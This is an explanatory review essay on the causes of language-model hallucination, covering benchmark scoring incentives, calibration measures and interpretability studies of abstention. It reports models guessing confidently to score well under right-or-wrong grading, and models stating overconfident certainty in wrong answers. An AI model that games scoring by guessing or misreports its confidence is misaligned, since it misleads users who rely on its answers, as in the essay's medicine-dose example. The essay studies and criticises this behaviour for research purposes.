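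Kalai and colleagues show that companies care about these scores. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results for many of the same tests. This evidence is circumstantial, and it does not measure how much less a model would hallucinate if its developer had ignored accuracy. Researchers have now run a better test in several experiments, training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

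### Whether users want abstentions

Companies may also have a commercial reason to prefer models that rarely decline to answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions and o4-mini answered 99%. A customer who did not check the answers could well find o4-mini more helpful, and a company might hesitate to make its chatbot more cautious for fear of losing such customers. If so, changing how benchmarks are scored would remove only one of the reasons to guess.

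In its published rules for its models, OpenAI says that indicating uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. But what users want probably depends on how much a mistake would harm them. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. That threshold should be much higher for someone checking the dose of a medicine, while someone choosing a name for a pub quiz team doesn't need one. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties for wrong answers would ideally reflect these harms, but that this is impractical because the harms vary with the problem and the user. They therefore accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions state them.

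Stating a confidence threshold solves the problem for tests but not for ordinary conversation, where users seldom state one. Even a model that follows every stated threshold needs a default for a user who simply asks when Kalai was born, and its developer has to choose that default. The objection therefore extends the incentive view more than it refutes it. If customers prefer confident answers, the market would reward guessing just as binary grading does, and it would be harder to reform.

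### Errors about documents in front of the model

Models also misreport documents that users give them. In these cases the right answer is in the prompt, so it is odd to say the model guessed because it did not know.

Some of these cases are guesses after all. Many companies connect a model to a search tool or a collection of documents. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model has to guess or abstain. The proof about binary grading does not depend on where a model gets its information, so it also applies to models with search. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests such commercial products and scores them both by accuracy and with a penalty of 4 points for each wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. The products are not told about the penalty, so the test measures how readily they abstain in the form in which they are sold.

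In other cases, the model has the information it needs but misreads or miscopies it, so it isn't guessing. For example, a document might give a contract's end date as March and the model's summary give it as May. DeepSeek-V3 made a similar error when it miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues accept that search may not help with such errors. Rewarding abstention could help only if the model had some sign that its summary might be wrong. These errors fit the capability view better.

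They do not seem to be the main problem when the documents are short and clear. Hu, Tong and colleagues found that leading models made almost no mistakes about pairs of scientists once both profiles were in the prompt. This may not hold for long or badly organised documents.

### Whether benchmark designers have changed their scoring

Some rankings and tests have changed their scoring, though binary grading remains common. The clearest change in a prominent ranking is in the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score for each model and is published by Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience. VentureBeat reported that version 4, released in January 2026, gave accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate a weight of 6.25% each. In version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of accuracy to 10% and gave non-hallucination, which is 100%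 minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%.

These weights are large enough to matter. Recall the invented Model B, which had an accuracy of 40% and abstained on 45 of 100 questions. Its non-hallucination score is 75%, so in version 5 it earns

0.10 × 40 + 0.05 × 75 = 7.75 index points

If the model guessed on the 45 questions, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time, its accuracy would rise to 49% but its non-hallucination score would fall to zero. It would then earn 4.9 points, 2.85 fewer than before. When version 5 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 was in first place, only one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But under version 4's equal weights, the same guessing would have lowered the model's score by about 4.1 points, so the change in October 2026 weakened the incentive to abstain.

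The index also still contains tests that reward guessing. It gives a 10% weight to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis marks these answers right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining. If Model B abstained on 45% of the questions, with the same odds of guessing correctly, it would lose 9 points of accuracy and so 0.9 index points. Two of the other tests, in which agents work in a computer terminal, are also pass or fail.

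The company has gone further in a separate ranking, its Decision Index, for models that pick from a fixed set of options and attach a probability to each. One of its tests uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. Artificial Analysis calculates the score for each question as

50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer, and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 54.5 points if it reports 30% and only 36.5 if it reports 90%. The formula amounts to applying a confidence target at every threshold from 0 to 1 and averaging the results, which avoids having to pick one. But it requires a probability for each option, and most chatbots answer in prose.

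Other new scoring rules penalize errors without rewarding abstention. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs outside its main index, any material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. A judge also can't pass a task if the agent leaves out something the marking criteria require. An agent that is unsure of a case citation therefore gains by omitting it only if the criteria don't require it.

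In December, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) described Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. The leading model scored 92.4%. Requiring repeated success makes luck much less useful, since a guess with a 30% chance of being right has only about a 0.2% chance of being right five times in a row. But unless a test also scores wrong answers below abstentions, guessing still can't lower a model's score.

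## The view that hallucination is a failure of calibration

On the calibration view, a hallucination is a wrong answer given with too much confidence. Suppose someone asks two models for Kalai's birthday. One answers "15 June" and the other answers "15 June, but that is close to a random guess". They have the same knowledge, but only the unhedged answer misleads the reader. The fault is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, which a model can have or avoid at any level of ability. Kalai and colleagues similarly write that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

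### Four kinds of mismatch

Hu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2026, apply the idea to much more than false statements. For each failure they ask what distribution of outputs the model produces and what distribution it should match. They arrive at four overlapping kinds of miscalibration:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Outputs do not follow the odds that the prompt sets | GPT-4o may pick 7 over 60% of the time when it should pick a random number from 1 to 10 |
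| Semantic | Confidence does not match correctness | A model confidently counts two Rs in "strawberry" |
| Distributional | Outputs cover too little of the range of valid answers | Stories with a Black main character repeat the same few slang words |
| Metacognitive | The model misjudges its own competence | A model spends a thousand tokens working out 2 + 3 |

Hallucination is mostly the semantic kind, though a model that answers when it should abstain has also misjudged its competence.

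This position paper has no experiments of its own and relies on other people's studies. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers found that every model they tested on SimpleQA stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. Another study gave models the odds of a biased coin, such as a 70% chance of heads. The models could repeat the figure, but their probabilities of producing "heads" or "tails" did not match it. A model can therefore describe a probability without acting on it, which matters for how researchers measure confidence.

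### Three measures of confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer as it generates it. Researchers can compare this probability with the model's accuracy, but many companies do not provide it. The probability is also hard to interpret when an answer can be worded in many ways, because "15 June", "June 15th" and "the fifteenth of June" each receive part of it.

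Stated confidence is the number or phrase that a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Anyone can collect it, but it is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on text teaches a model to talk about confidence as people do, but not how often such confidence is justified. People rarely write that they are 1/365 certain of a date, so a model has few examples of such honesty to imitate.

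Behavioural calibration means that a model answers only when its confidence is above a stated target. The model does not have to state its confidence as a number. This approach also avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways, since an auditor only has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose it assigns each date a probability of 1/365, writes "95% sure" when asked how confident it is, and gives a date even under a confidence target of 75%. Its probabilities are reasonable, but its stated confidence and its behaviour are not. Another model might accurately report that it is "30% sure" and still answer under the same target.

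### Calibration error in ten answers

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get five right. Model C states 90% confidence in five answers, of which 3 are right, and 60% in the other five, of which 2 are right. Its expected calibration error is

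5/10 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25

| | Stated confidence and results | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% on five answers (3 right), 60% on five (2 right) | 0.25 | 0.305 |
| Model D | 80% on five answers (4 right), 20% on five (1 right) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Model E | 50% on all ten answers (5 right) | 0 | 0.25 |

Model D has a calibration error of zero, yet it answered all ten questions, including five on which its confidence was only 20%. Calibration error measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, not whether it should have answered. Users don't ordinarily ask for a confidence estimate, so Model D would probably state the four wrong answers among those five as fact. Abstaining on those five questions would lose one right answer and avoid four wrong ones, raising its net score from 0 to +30.

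Model E also has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. With any confidence threshold, it would answer every question or none. The Brier score does distinguish it from Model D. This score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence.

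The measured calibration error also depends on how researchers group the answers. Suppose a model stated 80% confidence in each of five answers and got one right, then stated 20% confidence in each of another five and got four right. Its confidence would be badly misleading, but a researcher who put all ten answers in one group would find an average confidence of 50%, an accuracy of 50% and no calibration error.

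### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that large models could propose answers and then estimate fairly well the probability that each was true. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but they were less well calibrated there.

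Kalai and colleagues reprint two plots, published by OpenAI in 2023, of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The plots compare the probability the model gave to an option with how often that option was right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Hu and colleagues conclude that base models are often calibrated already, so developers just need to stop destroying that calibration.

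Reinforcement learning may have damaged the model's internal estimates of confidence less than the plots suggest. Suppose a model has learned enough to give answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If it picks each letter at those rates, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always picks A, it will be right 60% of the time. Binary rewards therefore push the probability of writing "A" towards 100%, even if the model has learned nothing new about the question. That probability is then a poor measure of confidence, but the model could still represent the original 60% internally. The plots also cover only one model, which had to pick a letter, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning made it less willing to abstain.

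According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4's report was the last from a major developer to include calibration plots. They checked reports on later models from ten companies, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no measure of calibration in any of them.

### Stated confidence in current models

Outside researchers have measured the calibration that the companies left out, mostly by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that the data company Scale AI ran on OpenAI's reasoning models in April 2025, using Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on reading charts and on 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does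 a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to predict which open conjectures in geometry it could settle, and then had it try.

| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 93% | 8.0% | Han and colleagues |
| o3 | Humanity's Last Exam | 55% | 20.3% | Han and colleagues |
| o3 | GSM8K | 84% | 96.7% | Han and colleagues |
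| GPT-5.6 Sol | Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | Sánchez |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial documents | about 98% | about 82% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5 | Charts | 89.3% | 97.1% | Sánchez |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Charts | 97.8% | 84.3% | Sánchez |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% | Khaitan and colleagues |

Overconfidence is common but not universal, and the same model can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. GPT-5.6 Sol stated nearly the same confidence about the charts and the documents, but it was right much less often about the documents. It seems almost perfectly calibrated on charts, but that may only mean the chart questions were easy enough for its accuracy to match its usual confidence.

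A model can also appear better calibrated without getting much better at telling which of its answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, Scale measures calibration error as the root mean square gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. The error was 83 percentage points for o1 and 34 for o3. But when Han and colleagues replaced o3's stated confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error was still only 36. o3 had mostly spread its confidence more widely than o1, without giving higher numbers to the answers that were right.

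The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. When asked to explain its confidence on GSM8K, o3 did not do so, but its calibration error still fell from 24 to 9 points, while its accuracy hardly changed.

In late 2026, Scale Labs' public leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* listed calibration errors of 20 to 57 points for nine of its top ten models. The first models tested had errors above 80. Higher accuracy could account for much of that fall. A model that always states 94% confidence has an error of 86 points if it gets 8% of the questions right, and 39 points if it gets 55% right. The most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% right and had an error of 39. The runner-up got 46.5% right and had an error of 20, so it could not have been stating 94% every time.

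The way questions were chosen for Humanity's Last Exam also makes models look overconfident. Its creators accepted a question only if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 90 right. On a test made up of the ten it missed, it would have 90% confidence and no right answers. This affects the models used as filters most, but later models may share their weaknesses. According to the encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse also suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers in the key for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

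Some of the same models look better on a different test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 private questions with four options each. Some require calculation or spatial reasoning, and others ask for a particular word in a well-known book. Fifty are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. On Humanity's Last Exam in February 2026, these two models had calibration errors of 46 and 50 points.

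Five of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Brier scores also depend on accuracy, so they don't measure calibration alone. But on the unknowable questions, the strong models tended to state 25%, the right figure for a blind guess among four options, though they were right more often than that. They can therefore report ignorance when a prompt asks for a number, which makes it harder to blame all their unhedged guesses on an inability to do so.

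Khaitan and colleagues found a useful signal even in very poor estimates. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed unclear or already settled problems, which left 87. The model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled only 9. Those 9 included 6 of the 26 problems to which it had given at least a 70% chance, and only 3 of the other 61. A randomly chosen settled problem would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsettled one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random estimates.

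Some of the conjectures shared a method of proof, so the nine successes are not nine independent pieces of evidence. The task also involves forecasting rather than stating facts, and a failed proof attempt is not a hallucination if the model reports the failure. The result still shows that a model can greatly overestimate how likely it is to succeed while ranking problems better than chance.

### Whether calibrated models must hallucinate

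Kalai and Vempala proved that calibrated models must hallucinate, while Hu and colleagues hold that models hallucinate because they are miscalibrated. Both can be true because the theorem is about how a base model spreads probability over texts, and the calibration view is about what an assistant's answer conveys to a reader.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a weather forecaster cannot tell which in advance. If he says "30% chance of rain" every day, his forecasts are calibrated and mislead nobody. If he instead announces "it will rain" on a random 30% of days and "it will stay dry" on the rest, his forecasts match the overall frequency of rain, but 70% of his rain forecasts are wrong.

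If a base model gives each of 365 dates an equal probability of being a stranger's birthday and then writes one of them, its statement will be false 364 times out of 365. The probabilities can still be perfectly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because they match what can be inferred from the training text. A model that has learned nothing about language can also be calibrated in this sense, by giving every possible text the same probability.

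An assistant with the same information can reply that it doesn't know. Replying this way makes it a poorly calibrated model of its training text, so the theorem no longer implies that it must hallucinate. But its behaviour is calibrated, because it abstains when its best answer is very unlikely to be right. Kalai and colleagues therefore see no reason in principle why post-training could not eliminate hallucination.

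Restoring GPT-4's original probabilities would therefore not be enough to stop an assistant from inventing birthdays. The assistant would also have to use those probabilities to decide whether to answer.

### Whether miscalibration explains anything

If a model is wrong far more often than its confident tone implies, calling it miscalibrated describes the problem without explaining what produced it. Miscalibration is still not the same thing as hallucination, since calibration is a property of many answers together, and even a calibrated model is sometimes confidently wrong.

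Hu and colleagues accept this but point to other causes, namely right-or-wrong scoring and a dilemma in training. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" may keep it from giving facts it has learned, while training it only on correct answers pushes it to guess.

Hu and colleagues are less cautious when they defend grouping the four kinds of miscalibration together. Critics might say that each problem needs its own solution, since stereotyped stories come from training on human preferences and false statements come from gaps in knowledge. Hu and colleagues reply that separate solutions are patches. A search tool can supply a missing fact, for example, but the model's confidence in its own knowledge stays unreliable. They want developers to target a shared "root", models' inability to represent their own uncertainty accurately.

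The four failures can have the same mathematical description without having the same cause, and the measurements give little evidence of a single shared defect. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score on *ConfidenceBench* but was clearly overconfident about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to calibrated on charts but overconfident about documents. There is also no obvious reason a model that learned to pick random numbers evenly would invent fewer birthdays.

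The better defence of the view is that it can locate a fault without explaining the fault's origin. Hu and colleagues give the example of a medical model that settles on a diagnosis before it has enough evidence. If the model is highly confident in the wrong diagnosis, its confidence estimate is wrong. If its confidence is low and it gives the diagnosis anyway, its rule for when to answer is wrong. Both models give the patient the same wrong diagnosis, and an accuracy score would record the same error, but the first needs better estimates and the second needs a rule that makes it ask questions or abstain when its confidence is low.

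Measurement can also show whether a fault is easy to correct. A fixed adjustment works only if the error is consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates for the conjectures were about six times too high on average. Dividing them by six would bring the average close to the true success rate without changing the ranking, though the same correction might not suit another set of problems.

Hu and colleagues argue that a system can use its confidence without displaying it, for example by searching the web or passing a question to a person when confidence is low. This is their reply to the objection that users prefer direct answers to constant percentages. Such a system still needs confidence that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Model E was perfectly calibrated, but it stated 50% on every question, so the system could not use that confidence to decide which questions to look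 up or pass on.

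## Whether models can detect that they do not know

If a model has some internal signal that its date for Kalai's birthday is a guess but states the date anyway, the fault lies in how it uses the signal, as the incentive view requires. The absence of such a signal would support the capability view.

A model may hold a signal of uncertainty that it doesn't put into words, so its stated confidence can't settle whether it can detect that it doesn't know. Researchers therefore look at how its answers vary and at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They usually report how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

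### Semantic entropy

DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai three different birthdays on three tries. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this kind of inconsistency into a score. They ask a model the same question several times and group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. In its simplest form, the score is

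semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

| Question | Three answers | Groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital Paris" | One | 0 |
| When is Kalai's birthday? | "3 July", "15 June", "1 January" | Three | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |

A measure that compared only the wording would give both questions a score of 1.10. Ten answers that split eight to two would have a semantic entropy of 0.50.

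Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers per question and averaged the results over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79. Entropy based on wording and a classifier trained on the model's activations both scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. The result hardly changed between models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The method also worked on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, after the researchers turned each claim into questions.

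The method can group answers wrongly. A Llama model said in some answers that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998, and in others that it launched on 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. More fundamentally, the method can miss a misconception that a model has learned, because the model may repeat it every time, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

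### Signals within a single answer

Semantic entropy needs several answers, but some of the same information is available from a single answer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used the average log-probability a model gave to the words of its answer. This average separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, even in a model with 1 billion parameters.

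Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy without generating many answers. According to *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025), simple patterns in the activations separate correct from incorrect recall before the model has written its answer.

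But a probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether it affects what the model does, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output.

### Known names and the default to decline

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to study whether Google's Gemma models can detect what they do not know. This tool breaks a model's activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Some features were active almost only for people and things the model knew about, and others almost only for unknown ones. Strengthening a known-entity feature made the model more likely to invent facts about a made-up athlete. The features came from the base model but also changed how often the chat model declined to answer, so post-training probably reused a mechanism that formed in pretraining.

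*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes a similar mechanism in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, traced which features strengthened or suppressed others, and tested the results on the original model.

Without the chat format, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin played, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features, so Haiku declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names increase that activation.

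A question about Michael Jordan activates features for Jordan, which activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

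A half-familiar name can turn off the default by mistake. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, Haiku declined. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's. Suppressing these features enough made Haiku decline. Because the mechanism responds to whether the model recognises a name, the model can answer even when it does not know the particular fact.

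These results contradict the claim that language models lack metacognition entirely, at least for Haiku. But they come from a few chosen examples, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features much more than ordinary prompts change them. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, so they have found only part of the mechanism.

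### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from each of five families, on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. The models could not answer half of the questions, because they asked about unsolved problems or the future, asked about a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed a document that the researchers had removed.

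Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers listed 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and counted all the others as the start of an answer. They then calculated

margin = highest score of an answer token − highest score of an abstention token

A positive margin means the model will probably answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

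The margin tended to be lower on unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the models answered those. This share ranged from 11% in the larger Qwen model to 41% in the smaller Gemma.

The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components. These are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process it at each position. To find the components that matter, the researchers gave the most promising ones a gate, a number from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and adjusted the gates in stages:

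1. They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they added pressure to open every gate. They called components whose gates stayed closed "abstention-promoting".
3. Starting again from the result of step 1, they added pressure to close every gate. They called components whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting".

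They ignored components that simply followed the pressure. They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it had the same role in at least eight of the runs. The resulting circuit contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components. Components that promoted commitment tended to come earlier in the model than those that promoted abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

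The researchers then multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model answered anyway:

| Model | Normal | Output × 3 | Output × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 34.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19.5% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 22.8% | 33.2% |
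| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| Ministral 3B | 25.2% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 38.0% | 24.5% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 10.8% |
| Average | 29.6% | 19.7% | 26.3% |

Tripling the output cut false answers by a third on average, but abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. The change mostly made the models more cautious rather than better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

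Gemma behaved differently from the other families. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components hardly affected it, but multiplying that output by 1,000 considerably reduced its false answers. In the other families, false answers returned almost to their usual level at 1,000. A component that strong overwhelms the rest of the model, so Nguyen and colleagues take the result to show what it can do alone. They conclude that the abstention-promoting components cannot guarantee abstention. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting components by 1,000 nearly eliminated needless abstentions in every family, though 5.9% remained in the larger Gemma.

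The names of the two groups are a little misleading. Removing the abstention-promoting components should make a model answer more, and on average it did, but in four of the ten models it turned more answers into abstentions than abstentions into answers. Removing the commitment-promoting components also made models answer more, which is the opposite of what their name suggests. The researchers attribute this to these components carrying much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

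The best evidence that models fail to use information they have comes from a small neural network that the researchers trained to read the circuit. In 81.4% of cases, it correctly decided whether to answer, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins, and it reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit scored 69.4%. Semantic entropy scored 54.9%, where guessing would score 50%, possibly because a model that declines every time is as consistent as one that gives the same answer every time.

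However, the study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones, such as Kalai's birthday. Noticing that a passage doesn't mention something is closer to reading comprehension than to knowing the limits of one's memory. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, Llama 3B said that data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The researchers counted this as a false answer to an open research question, but many doctors would probably agree with it.

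### Whether models act on their confidence

A study of ordinary factual questions comes closer to the birthday case. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek (671 billion parameters), Qwen (80 billion) and Gemma 3 (27 billion) on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four options each. The models first had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability of each choice. The models then answered the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

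The models tended to abstain on questions where their earlier confidence had been low. The effect of confidence was about ten times larger than the effect of alternative explanations, such as the question's topic. When the researchers told the models to answer only above a stated threshold, confidence again predicted which questions they skipped. This is close to the test suggested earlier for the invented Model A, where a penalty is added without retraining.

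The researchers also changed Gemma's activations. Gemma abstained less when they pushed the activations towards the pattern for high confidence, and more when they pushed them the other way. But they had found this pattern by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred its answer over abstaining with questions where the preference was slight. The pattern may therefore represent how ready Gemma is to abstain, as well as its confidence in the answer.

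The prompt also encouraged caution, with a warning that some questions might have no correct option and the line "It's better to be safe than sorry". Even so, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Some models can evidently use their confidence when a prompt encourages this, but this doesn't show that they use it in ordinary conversation.

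### Errors that look like knowledge

The evidence so far suggests that a guess usually leaves some trace. Some errors leave much less. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied "self-consistent" errors, in which a model's main answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. The table shows how well several methods told errors from right answers when Llama 3.1 8B answered science questions:

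| Method | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe that also reads a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy does no better than chance on the repeated errors because it relies on answers disagreeing. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a replacement that raises AUROC by more than 13% on average in cases where semantic entropy indicates confidence. The probe in the table did much better than chance on the repeated errors, so even these can be partly detected from the activations.

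One cause is a misleading association, like the shortcuts that Hu, Tong and colleagues studied. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which helps a model answer where he worked but can also lead it to give Chicago as his birthplace. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two open models to complete 12,293 factual statements. For each error, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. If this changed the model's output more than it did for a typical correct answer, they classed the error as "associated" with the name.

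Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. A probe of the model's final activations detected the unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but the associated ones with only 0.69. Using the probability of the answer instead gave 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Haiku's answer about Karpathy fits this account, because a familiar name triggered the same process as a known fact would have.

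The mix of errors depends on how popular the subject is. For subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's completions were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated. There is therefore more likely to be a usable warning sign when a model is asked about an obscure subject than about a well-known one.

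Models can also be confidently wrong on questions they otherwise answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then made harmless changes to the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Depending on the model and prompt, such changes led to wrong answers on 3–7% of the selected questions from one trivia set and 7–14% from another. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

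These percentages are weak evidence of how common such errors are in normal use, because the researchers provoked the errors. But the percentages show that a confidence threshold would miss some false answers even when the model knows the right one. There is a good case for the capability view on these errors and the associated ones. The case for the incentive view is better on invented facts about obscure people, where the models studied had a fairly clear signal that they did not know.

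### Probes on new kinds of question

A probe that works on one set of questions may fail on another. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and leading detectors performed almost randomly outside the data they were trained on. The paper attributes this to their learning cues specific to a task or dataset.

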